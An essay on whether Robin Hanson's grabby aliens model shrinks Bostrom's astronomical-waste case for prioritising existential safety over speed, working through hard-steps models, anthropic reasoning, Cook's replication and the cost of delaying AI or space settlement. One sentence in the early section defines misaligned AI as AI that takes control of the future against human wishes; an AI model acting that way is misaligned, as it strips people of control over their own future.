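# Do grabby aliens shrink the astronomical stakes of AI risk and delay?

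## The astronomical waste argument and the grabby aliens model

Astronomical waste is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the value lost while stars burn for billions of years with nobody using their energy. In 2003 he argued that the loss is enormous, and that anyone who wants to maximize future well-being should therefore care more about whether humanity survives to settle space than about how soon it does so. "Grabby aliens" is the economist Robin Hanson's term for civilizations that spread fast through space and keep the territory they take. In 2021 he and three co-authors estimated that such civilizations already hold almost half of the universe and will hold all of it within a few billion years.

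If Hanson and his co-authors are right, humanity can have only a small part of what would otherwise be available to it. That would shrink the total at stake in human extinction, in AI that escapes human control, and in delay. Safety takes priority over speed whatever the size of that total, because delay and extinction both subtract from it.

### Counting the lost lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) sought a lower bound on the number of potential human lives lost through delay. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century of delay, but he assumed that a civilization could make productive use of everything that now goes to waste, and no known technology comes close to that. Bostrom reached a more modest figure by combining separate estimates.

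He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. A civilization with advanced nanotechnology could build a planet-sized computer powered by a star, and the estimate he borrows for its output is 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Simulating enough of the surroundings to give a simulated mind ordinary human experiences adds little to the bill. So the supercluster could run

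10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at any one time.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, so Bostrom also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and the loss would be over 10¹³ lives per second of delay. The two estimates differ by some fifteen orders of magnitude, but his argument relies only on both being huge.

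The step from lost lives to lost value requires ethical premises. The obvious choice is total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when. Bostrom also assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption about a civilization able to settle a supercluster. His argument does not require all of utilitarianism, and it works for views that value friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they do not discount the future or give a person's welfare less weight because many others are also doing well. These conditions need to hold only for a significant part of what the view counts as good.

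Bostrom's 2003 estimates cover only the Virgo Supercluster, which contains a small part of the resources a civilization could colonize. His sixth footnote explains that one supercluster is big enough to make the point, and that the larger the region, the less confident anyone can be that aliens will not have settled significant parts of it before humans could arrive. His figures therefore already allow for distant aliens. The objection that aliens will take most of the universe applies only to larger totals than Bostrom's, unless the aliens come as close as the Virgo Supercluster.

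### From speed to safety

Starting settlement one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives, which few other good deeds could match. Bostrom presents this apparent case for speed but then argues against prioritising it, because settlement might never happen.

Bostrom calls a danger an existential risk if it would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. Misaligned AI can meet the second condition even if some humans survive. Here, misaligned AI means AI that takes control of the future and pursues goals other than those humans would want on reflection.

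Bostrom states the trade-off between risk and delay without deriving it, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the usable future lasts *T* years and yields value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 of the total in expectation. The two balance when *d* = 0.01*T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so *T* is more than a billion, and cutting risk by one percentage point offsets a delay of over 10 million years. Realistically, people can cause or prevent delays of years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses as much expected value as a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing everything.

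The value produced per year appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels, so the result is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10³⁸ simulated minds or 10²³ biological ones, and whether humanity gets all of it or a hundredth. The comparison still assumes a steady rate of value over a fixed territory. Aliens undermine that assumption, because galaxies they reach first during a delay may be lost for good. The size of the future also matters when safety is compared with something outside the sum, such as curing a disease today.

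Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", but he does not extend this to everyone. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction is bad because it cuts short actual lives. In his 2003 example, six billion people would each lose about forty years. Someone with this view also has a reason to hurry, because people alive today gain from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

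Bostrom (2026) has since worked out that second case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which adopts the person-affecting view and asks when to launch AI far beyond human ability. If success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once increases overall life expectancy as long as the chance that the AI kills everyone is below 97%. In his models that allow for safety progress, the optimal delay is often short or zero. This does not retract the 2003 result, which he restates in a footnote. He leaves the impersonal analysis, which counts possible future generations, for later work, and he explicitly sets aliens aside as an "arcane" consideration.

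### Why humanity looks early

The case for grabby aliens starts from a puzzle about dates, which depends on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) recount in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Carter noticed a coincidence. Humans took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion. Evolution and stellar physics are not directly related, so there is no obvious reason for the two figures to be so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should find themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts. On most planets it never evolves, and where it does, it has to do so within the star's lifetime.

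He put the difficulty down to hard steps, stages in the evolution of advanced life that usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are popular candidates. Take a single hard step with average waiting time *a*, on a planet habitable for a much shorter time *T*. The chance that the step happens in time is about *T*/*a*. For *n* hard steps in a row it is about

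*T*ⁿ ÷ (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ),

with one factor of *T*/*a* for each step, and *n*! because the steps must come in the right order. Nobody knows the waiting times. They do not depend on *T*, however, so the chance rises in proportion to *T*ⁿ for as long as it remains small. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing advanced life. One that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance.

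The same mathematics applies to cancer. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the expected wait for each is much longer than a human lifetime, so almost no cell acquires them all. But a body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. Similarly, almost no planet would produce an advanced civilization, but with enough planets, some would.

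*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) combines this power law with estimates of when habitable stars form and how long they last. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If planets around those stars stay habitable for even a small part of that time, the power law puts nearly all advanced life in the distant future. More than 99% of it appears after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for longer than 50 billion years. With six hard steps, humanity is still among roughly the first tenth of advanced life to appear even if habitability is capped at 10 billion years, about the Sun's lifetime.

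Humanity can count as early even if the civilizations it is compared with might never exist. In *Humans Are Early*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine that advanced life is so rare that our region of the universe would have stayed dead forever without us. One could still work out when a civilization would be likely to appear if one appeared at all, and 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is surprisingly soon.

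A less exotic solution to the puzzle is that planets around small, long-lived stars are sterile. Such planets often keep one face to their star, endure violent flares or lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that the puzzle remains if these planets are merely less suitable for life than Earth; almost all of them have to be ruled out. That requires assuming that advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Many planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter little.

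The number of hard steps is less settled than the algebra. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) estimates only two or three after allowing for the hundreds of millions of years that Earth's environment took to respond to each biological breakthrough. Mills and colleagues propose that there were none.

### Expanding aliens as a deadline

Suppose that some civilizations expand, and that nothing new can evolve in the space they hold. A civilization that sees an apparently empty universe must then have arisen before the expansion reached it. Without expansion, the power law would put most advanced life trillions of years in the future. With it, every habitable planet will be occupied by then, so this later life never evolves. Humanity's appearance at 13.8 billion years would look early next to that later life, but it is not unusual among the civilizations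 that do appear.

In this model, a grabby civilization expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds, keeps that space until another grabby civilization stops it, and prevents new civilizations from arising there. A quiet civilization doesn't expand, doesn't last, or doesn't make visible changes. Humanity is quiet so far, but Hanson and colleagues suppose that it has some chance of giving rise to a grabby civilization, and that this will happen within about ten million years if it happens at all.

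To explain why a civilization would keep expanding for billions of years, the authors point to Earth, where species and cultures have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, and where those that spread left more descendants, whatever their motives. They concede that the chance of any particular civilization doing this may be tiny. But a few exceptions would be enough to fill the universe, since quiet civilizations do nothing to stop them.

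Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simpler model without hard steps to show how few galaxies need to launch self-copying probes for the probes to have filled half of the universe by now. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first launches were possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one galaxy in a million is enough. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. The model does not show that any civilization has started expanding, but Hanson takes humanity's early appearance as evidence that some have.

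### Fitting the model to three observations

In the simulations, grabby civilizations appear at random places, expand as spheres at a common speed, and stop where they meet. Early ones end up with the largest territories, and later ones fill the gaps between them. Three numbers determine the pattern: the power in the power law, the rate at which grabby civilizations arise, and the speed at which they expand.

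The power is estimated from Earth's history. In the model, on the rare planets where all the hard steps succeed, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty, so *n* steps divide the habitable window into *n* + 1 stretches of similar length. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests 12.5 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain before complex life becomes impossible, which suggests 3.9 steps. The two estimates do not agree very well. After correcting for the move from single planets to galaxy-sized volumes, Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

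Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations from today's date. If humanity might soon give rise to one, and our place and time are not special, then 13.8 billion years is roughly a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. That fixes the rate to within about a factor of two. They argue that the inference holds even if humanity never becomes grabby. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging, from the way things move, that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half metre. You would have learned something about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

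The speed comes from an empty sky. If grabby civilizations hold much of the universe, and their territories look different, the ones in view should typically appear far larger than the full Moon. Astronomers see nothing of the kind. Now, light from an alien territory always runs ahead of its advancing edge. When the edge is slow, the light has a long head start, and there is a broad zone from which observers can see the aliens before the aliens arrive. When the edge moves at nearly the speed of light, that zone is thin, and almost anyone placed to see the aliens would already be inside their territory. So not seeing them points to fast expansion. Speeds below a third of the speed of light fit badly, and the authors settle on more than half. (This inference fails if the aliens change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed.)

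From these three numbers, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If the power is higher, civilizations are closer together, so each controls fewer galaxies and they meet sooner. The galaxy counts assume that civilizations keep the galaxies they hold when they meet and do not fight over them.

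Hanson and colleagues count many small galaxies and use an average of about 10⁸ stars per galaxy. At that average, these territories would contain between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ stars, or one to about three hundred times Bostrom's count for the Virgo Supercluster. This rough conversion suggests that a typical grabby civilization would have at least as many stars as Bostrom assumed in 2003.

Humanity may not become a grabby civilization. Under the model, quiet civilizations must outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one for even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. A ratio that high would mean that civilizations at our stage almost never go on to expand, so finding neighbours in the galaxy would be a bad sign for our own future.

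The authors' press release, Grabby Aliens (2021), opens by declaring that aliens are real. The paper is more careful and calls its model "plausibly over-simplified". It fits three parameters to three observations, which leaves none to test the model, so the case for grabby aliens rests mostly on how much humanity's early appearance needs explaining.

### Hanson's moral

In *What Is At Stake?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that if aliens are going to fill the universe, plenty of advanced creatures will choose to live, whatever humans do. He says this would disprove a story he attributes to today's elites, in which all future value in the universe depends on us and a bad enough choice, about global warming or AI for instance, could destroy all of it.

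Hanson divides what depends on us into two parts. The first is our descendants' experience before they meet aliens, a period of about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The second is our influence afterwards on the mix of cultures that forms as civilizations, perhaps hundreds or more, meet and affect one another. From then on, he thinks, survival matters much less in itself than whether humans have anything to offer that others would copy, or that humans could force on them, and whether that improves the mix. He thinks people should work about as hard to become worth emulating as they do to avoid extinction.

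This differs from Bostrom's way of valuing the future, which counts lives and does not count cultural influence separately. But a total utilitarian must also count alien lives, since that view values well-being whoever has it. Hanson still considers what remains large, because a billion years leaves time for an enormous number of descendants. He writes that "an astronomical amount" of future value depends on what we do now, though not all of it.

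The post gives no figure for that amount. In the comments, a reader asked what fraction of the accessible universe aliens will colonize even if humanity never expands. The reader also asked how much of the space that humanity would reach first would stay empty forever without us, and how much aliens would eventually reach.

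## How much of the reachable universe humanity would get

The reachable universe is all the galaxies that probes leaving Earth now could ever reach. It is only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away ever faster. Humanity's first-arrival share is the part of the reachable universe that a civilization from Earth would get to before anyone else. The recovered share, *r*, is the part of that first-arrival share that aliens would eventually settle if humanity never did.

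If humanity is alone, its first-arrival share is 100% and *r* is zero. If aliens are common, humanity might arrive first at only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and aliens would eventually take nearly all of that if humanity didn't, so *r* would be close to 100%. But a smaller first-arrival share does not always mean a high *r*. A single alien civilization near the far edge of humanity's reach would get to the galaxies on its own side first, but the expansion of space would keep it from crossing to the other side. Humanity would lose a good part of the reachable universe, but most of what it kept would otherwise stay empty. Aliens who start late are limited in the same way. At 80% of the speed of light, a civilization that sets out 10 billion years from now can reach only 15% of the volume that humanity can.

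### Reasoning from our own existence

Both shares depend on how common expanding civilizations are, and nobody has seen one. The evidence is that humanity exists, that it appeared when it did, and that the sky looks empty. Philosophers disagree about how to use our existence as evidence.

On the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. If two hypotheses start out equally likely, but civilizations like ours are a thousand times as common on one of them, SIA makes that one a thousand times as likely as the other. On the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen class. SSA therefore favours hypotheses on which we would be more typical of that class. The number of observers like us doesn't matter in itself, provided the universe is large enough to contain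 at least one on either hypothesis. Hanson and colleagues use SSA implicitly, with civilizations that are not yet grabby as the class. They count humanity's early date as evidence of grabby aliens because, without a deadline for such civilizations to appear, that date would make us very untypical.

SIA on its own would favour ever more crowded universes, but crowded universes leave little empty space for a civilization like ours to appear in. Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, put the two effects into one formula. Let *γ* be the rate at which civilizations at our stage arise in empty space, *q* the chance that one of them goes on to expand, and *v* the speed of expansion. The number of civilizations that appear when we did, in space that nobody has taken, is proportional to

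*γ* × e^(−*γqv*³*s*),

where *s* is a constant that adds up all the places and times from which aliens could have got here by now. The exponential is the fraction of the universe that is still free today. The product is largest when *γqv*³*s* equals 1, and then about 37% of the universe is free. So someone who starts with no idea how common civilizations are, even to the nearest power of ten, and who accepts SIA, should expect aliens to hold a large part of the universe already.

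SIA also makes it less likely that humanity expands at all. There is more room for civilizations like ours if few of them expand, so Olson and Ord find that SIA divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*. If 1% and 90% were equally likely before, 1% is now 90 times as likely as 90%. This shift has much less effect on the share humanity gets if it does expand, because the density of rivals depends on the product *γq*, which the formula constrains whatever *q* is.

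### An expected share of 5%

A 2019 simulation uses this reasoning to estimate both shares. It starts with a very wide range of guesses about how often an Earth-like planet produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies. It discards rates so high that aliens would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way, and weights the rest in proportion to the number of copies of us they imply. For each rate, civilizations appear at random, from the Big Bang until the universe is 60 billion years old, and spread at 80% of the speed of light. Finally, the simulation compares when aliens reach each group of galaxies with when probes from Earth would.

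If grabby aliens appear at the median rate, humanity arrives first at only 0.5% of the space it could reach, and aliens would eventually settle almost all of that if humanity didn't. Humanity would get far more at lower rates, which are less likely but raise the average to 5%. Without humanity, aliens would settle 64% of that 5%, and the other 36%, about 1.8% of the reachable universe, would stay empty. Under other assumptions about speed, planet formation and the time life needs to evolve, aliens would settle between about 50% and about 80% of humanity's share.

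The simulation assumes that civilizations take about as long to evolve as ours did, give or take a billion years or so, and it doesn't model hard steps. Its crowded universe follows from SIA and the absence of visible aliens, and that result would hold even if humanity turned out not to be early.

### Cook's model and Hanson's reply

Tristan Cook built a more detailed model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). It has eight uncertain parameters, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, and the speed of expansion. Cook assigns prior probabilities to each, then updates on when humanity appeared, Earth's past and remaining habitable time, and the absence of visible aliens.

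On SIA, Cook puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1% under each of his three sets of priors. On SSA, with the same class of observers that Hanson and colleagues used, he is about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the region we could ever affect. His SSA probability that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 64% to 92%, depending on the priors. Cook therefore failed to replicate the central result of Hanson and colleagues, even though he used their kind of reasoning.

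SSA favours any hypothesis that makes our arrival time typical. This could be because aliens take over planets before later life can evolve on them, or because planets around long-lived stars are sterile, so little life would evolve later anyway. Cook's main prior already makes sterile planets fairly likely.

Hanson objects to this in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Cook's prior for the longest habitable time has a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. Cook's priors for the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3. Hanson is not surprised that, if you assume few steps and short-lived planets, you have little need for aliens to explain why we are so early. He argues that without a deadline, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is at least 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization, so our being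 on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that the long-lived ones are sterile. With a deadline, civilizations can't arise during the long-lived planets' extra time, so most of that evidence disappears.

This shows that a deadline remains a possible explanation, but not that it is the better one. Cook also tried a prior with a median of 500 billion years, which gave only a 0.3% chance that habitability ends before 10 billion years. After the update, that chance rose to 55%, and the chance of being alone was still 58%. So on SSA, the case for neighbours depends on being very sure that planets around small stars can support advanced life.

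Humanity's share differs widely between two sample worlds in the Center on Long-Term Risk report. In the world that best fits the observations, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22% of it. A grabby civilization from Earth would get around 0.1% of our future light cone. The other world matters especially to a total utilitarian who counts copies, because each civilization like ours has so much to gain in it. Only about 150 grabby civilizations arise per volume, and one from Earth would get 31% of the light cone. Even if nobody else existed, it could reach only about 60% of the light cone, because it would expand at 85% of the speed of light.

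Someone who prefers SSA and shares Cook's priors should expect humanity to get a much larger share than in either world, since the most likely outcome is that humanity has no competition.

Even 0.1% of the reachable universe would be far more than the Virgo Supercluster, the only supercluster Bostrom counted. Virgo is part of a larger structure called Laniakea, which holds about 100,000 galaxies and stretches over half a billion light-years. The volume of 0.1% of the reachable universe is roughly that of three hundred spheres as wide as Laniakea. Bostrom's total of 10³⁸ simulated minds therefore still holds in all of these scenarios. A larger total based on the whole reachable universe would shrink by a factor of 20 if humanity's share is 5%, and by a factor of 1,000 if it is 0.1%. Both factors are small compared with the fifteen orders of magnitude between his two estimates.

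### Why the recovered share depends on counting copies

The average recovered share is sensitive to the possibility that we are alone, because humanity would have by far the most territory in that case. Suppose you give 10% credence to our being alone, and suppose that humanity's share would otherwise be 5%. The expected share is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%.

The world where we are alone contributes 10 of those 14.5 points, or 69%. If our share in the world with neighbours is 0.1% instead of 5%, the world where we are alone contributes 99%. Because nobody recovers anything in the world where we are alone, the overall *r* is at most 31% in the first case and below 1% in the second, even if aliens would recover every galaxy in the world with neighbours.

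This calculation holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what your act causes, if the credences don't favour worlds with more copies of us. Evidential decision theory also counts what your act indicates about agents who decide as you do. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us on planets we can never influence, and they make the same decisions we do.

Now redo the sum with copies. If each civilization gets 5% of the space it could reach, there is room for about twenty of them where there would otherwise be one, so the crowded world has about twenty times as many copies of us. Their territories together are as large as the one territory in the world where we are alone:

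- alone: 0.1 × 1 copy × 100% = 0.1
- crowded: 0.9 × 20 copies × 5% = 0.9

The crowded world now has 90% of the weight, the same as its initial credence. With a share of 0.1%, there would be about a thousand copies, and the result would be the same. If life is so rare that most regions the size of our reachable universe contain nobody, there are even fewer copies of us, and the world where we are alone gets even less weight.

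Applying this weighting to the full range of worlds in Cook's model gives a recovered share of 84%. This figure is approximate because it comes from measuring areas on Cook's published graphs. The 2019 simulation weights worlds the same way and gives 64%, which serves as the conservative estimate. Aliens would often arrive later than humanity, after more stars had burned out, and a rough allowance for this lowers the 84% to 79%.

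Without copies, the corresponding estimates are at most 1% with the 2019 simulation's priors and at most 50% with Cook's. The 50% limit is probably far too high, because it doesn't account for how much more territory humanity has when it is alone. If humanity has even odds of being alone and gets a 5% share otherwise, the method above gives an *r* of less than 5%.

The recovered share also depends on how one assigns probabilities to worlds. Someone who accepts SIA gets a high share even with causal decision theory, because SIA has already multiplied the probability of each world by the number of copies in it. One gets the low figures only by leaving copies out of both the probabilities and the decision.

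### Doubts about the model

Life may be very rare. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord combined the scientific uncertainty about each stage from planets to civilizations, and found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Cook chose his main prior to resemble theirs, so his results already allow for this. The prior matters little on SIA, because weighting by the number of observers overwhelms it, but it matters on SSA, where the possibility that life is rare partly explains the 85%.

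There may also have been no hard steps. Mills and colleagues suggest that complex cells, animals and humans each had to wait until Earth's environment could support them, and then evolved fairly quickly. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they grant that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced roughly evenly, as that model predicts, at intervals of about 0.84 billion years. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* Hanson replies that their alternative makes it a coincidence that the steps are evenly spaced, and that the spacing is similar to the billion or so years Earth has left. He adds that it doesn't explain the empty sky, which Watson also thinks the hard-steps model explains well. If civilizations arise easily on planets like Earth, something must stop nearly all of them from expanding. Humanity would then be less likely to expand, but if it did, it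 might have the reachable universe almost to itself.

The astronomer David Kipping more or less accepts that picture. Hanson quotes him in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* as suggesting that small red stars have no planets fit for creatures like us, and that aggressively expanding civilizations just don't arise. Kipping also complains that no experiment could falsify the hypothesis of near-light-speed expansion. Hanson answers that engineering studies, and eventually our own probes, will show which speeds are possible. Hanson mainly disagrees about how unlikely expansion is, since interstellar travel looks feasible and the biological and economic pressures to expand seem obvious. Kipping's point about red stars is stronger, because Cook's result on SSA depends on whether those stars have planets fit for creatures like us, but it has little effect on the estimates based on SIA.

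Aliens might also expand without visibly changing anything, and tolerate new life in their territory as long as it never becomes a rival. They could already be here, in which case humanity's first-arrival share might be close to zero. SIA favours this hypothesis over ordinary grabby aliens because quiet expansion leaves room for many more observers like us. The usual objection is that every faction would have to stay quiet for billions of years, since any that didn't would become visible. But a majority that wanted quiet might be able to enforce it.

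Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that quiet expansion would take little energy, which is a reason to expect it. By Ivliev's estimate, a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar panels near Earth collects in a few hours. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, so Ivliev would expect some to have reached the solar system or its neighbourhood by now. Since none have, Ivliev concludes that probably no long-lived civilization with this technology ever arose in the part of the galaxy from which it could have reached us.

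## What delay costs when aliens set the borders

If humanity starts settling space later, it can lose resources in three ways. Stars burn before anyone uses them, the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, and alien neighbours settle galaxies that humanity would have reached first. Measuring each loss as a fraction of humanity's future per year of delay lets us compare it directly with a change in existential risk.

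### Burning stars and receding galaxies

Bostrom's exchange rate, 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk, implies that delay loses about 10⁻⁹ of the total per year as stars burn unused. That may be too high. Ord (2021) points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7%. A civilization that could exploit black holes would therefore lose little from wasted starlight. Nobody knows whether that is practical, so 10⁻⁹ is the cautious figure.

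A patient civilization might not mind when it uses its resources. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so the most efficient plan may be to wait hundreds of billions of years before doing most of the computing. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned this. Even if the civilization waited, it would have to claim its galaxies early, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut off each group of galaxies from the rest.

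The loss to cosmic expansion is easier to estimate. The reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years for anything travelling at the speed of light, and that radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5 billion. That is about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Losing 1% would take 50 million years, and the percentages are much the same for slower probes. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion.

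Delay loses galaxies to cosmic expansion only if a civilization could otherwise spread to the edge of the reachable universe. If neighbours stop humanity long before that edge, we would never have reached the galaxies that slip past it. The loss to neighbours then mostly replaces the loss to cosmic expansion, so adding the two would overstate the total.

### Where the border falls

The loss to neighbours is easy to estimate roughly if we ignore the expansion of space. The back-of-the-envelope arithmetic below does not come from the literature.

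Suppose humanity and an alien civilization expand towards each other at the same speed *v*, and would meet after a time *T*. Humanity's territory then extends a distance *vT* in that direction. Now suppose humanity starts *d* years late. The aliens advance by *vd* in the meantime, and the two sides split the remaining gap equally, so the border ends up closer to us by *vd*/2. As a fraction of *vT*, that is *d*/(2*T*), and the speed cancels. If there are neighbours at similar distances on all sides, humanity's territory is roughly a ball, and a small fractional loss of radius means three times that loss of volume:

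fraction of territory lost ≈ 3 × *d*/(2*T*) = 1.5 *d*/*T*.

The formula is the same even if the aliens started long ago, because *T* runs from humanity's own start to the meeting. The table applies the formula to the range of meeting times that Hanson and colleagues estimate.

| Time until the meeting | Territory lost per year | Territory lost to a 20-year pause | Delay that offsets one percentage point of risk | The same, counting unused stars |
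|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 million years | 1.2 million years |
| 1 billion years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 million years | 4 million years |
| 2 billion years | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 13 million years | 5.7 million years |

If humanity is alone, delay loses a fraction of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per year to unused stars and the expansion of space combined, so reducing risk by one percentage point offsets about 8 million years of delay. The offset is therefore between 1 and 8 million years with or without alien neighbours, and the dispute between SIA and SSA hardly changes it.

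The formula is crude. It overstates the loss by placing every neighbour as close as the first one humanity meets, and understates it somewhat by treating a many-sided territory as a ball. If the aliens were much faster than us, the loss would at most double. The formula also assumes that a year's pause in AI development delays settlement by a full year, which is far from certain. Correcting for these problems would not come close to eliminating the difference between decades and millions of years.

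Some proposed bans would last longer than 20 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a global ban on advanced AI, want a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If the ban lasted a thousand years, the middle row of the table gives a total loss of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which a cut in existential risk of one in 400,000 would offset. If the ban never ended and humanity couldn't settle space without such AI, everything would be lost.

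A 20-year pause would lose humanity 1% of its territory if the meeting with aliens were 3,000 years away, in which case their advancing edge would already be inside the Milky Way. In the world that best fits the observations in the Center on Long-Term Risk report, the chance that light from any grabby civilization first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million. Cook thinks it is more likely that a civilization's light is already here and astronomers have failed to notice it.

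### A larger fraction of a smaller territory

If alien neighbours are closer, each year of delay loses a larger fraction of our territory, but the territory is so much smaller that the absolute loss falls. Halving the time until we meet them doubles the fraction lost per year and cuts the territory to an eighth of its size, so each year of delay loses a quarter as much territory at the border.

Humanity loses far fewer galaxies by delaying if it has alien neighbours than if it is alone. Alone, it loses three galaxies a year to the expansion of space, or 60 over a 20-year pause. Suppose instead that neighbours leave it 0.1% of the reachable universe, about 20 million galaxies, and that it meets them in a billion years. Each year of delay then loses it roughly 1/33 of a galaxy to them, so a 20-year pause loses it less than one galaxy.

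Aliens settle that galaxy instead, and a total utilitarian counts their well-being too. The loss is therefore only the difference between the value humanity would have created there and the value the aliens create. If they created 80% as much, four-fifths of the apparent loss would disappear. If they filled the galaxy with misery, the loss would be larger than it appears. Aliens don't reduce the loss from starlight wasted well inside humanity's own territory, because nobody else uses it.

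In a short passage on astronomical waste, Cook similarly says that grabby civilizations may strengthen or weaken Bostrom's point about delay. If they share our values, he writes, "the cosmic commons may still be put to good use" even if nobody ever expands from Earth. He adds that this doesn't apply on SSA, where humanity is probably the only civilization able to reach much of our future light cone. He doesn't explain how aliens would strengthen the point, but one way is that the later we start expanding, the closer to Earth our border with them will be.

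### Rivals as a reason to hurry

The economist Wim Naudé draws the opposite lesson from the prospect of rivals. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be artificial intelligences, and that they will be dangerous for two reasons. They may want to take our territory before we can expand into theirs. They may also reason as in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, where it is safest to destroy any civilization you find because you can't be sure of its intentions or that it won't suddenly overtake you. Naudé concludes that humanity should accelerate its own AI development as a precaution, since it may need AI to detect such aliens and defend itself. He says advanced AI would give us at least a small chance against an alien AI that might otherwise eventually drive us extinct.

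This argument supports having advanced AI eventually, but gives little reason to have it soon. Naudé uses Hanson's estimate of about 500 million years until we meet aliens, and 20 years is a 25-millionth of that. By the border formula, starting 20 years earlier would expand humanity's territory by a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so hurrying would do more harm than good if it raised existential risk by more than six chances in 100 million.

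Hostile aliens might be much closer. Naudé's example puts them at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. But he also expects them to have a head start of millions of years, and 20 years would do little to close that gap. His game theory adds little urgency, because he assumes that an attacker loses nothing by striking first and that peaceful contact benefits neither side, which guarantees that hostility wins. He concedes that artificial minds might prefer to collaborate or avoid each other. He also recommends radio silence and not looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, which conflicts with racing to expand.

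War could in principle make small delays matter more, if whoever is slightly ahead takes everything. In Cook's simple model of conflict, all the civilizations in our future light cone fight over it, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the volume it holds. A delay then cuts humanity's chance of winning by roughly the same tiny fraction as it cuts humanity's territory. If the older of two civilizations always won, a 20-year delay would change the outcome only if they had started within 20 years of each other, which is unlikely because starting dates are spread over billions of years.

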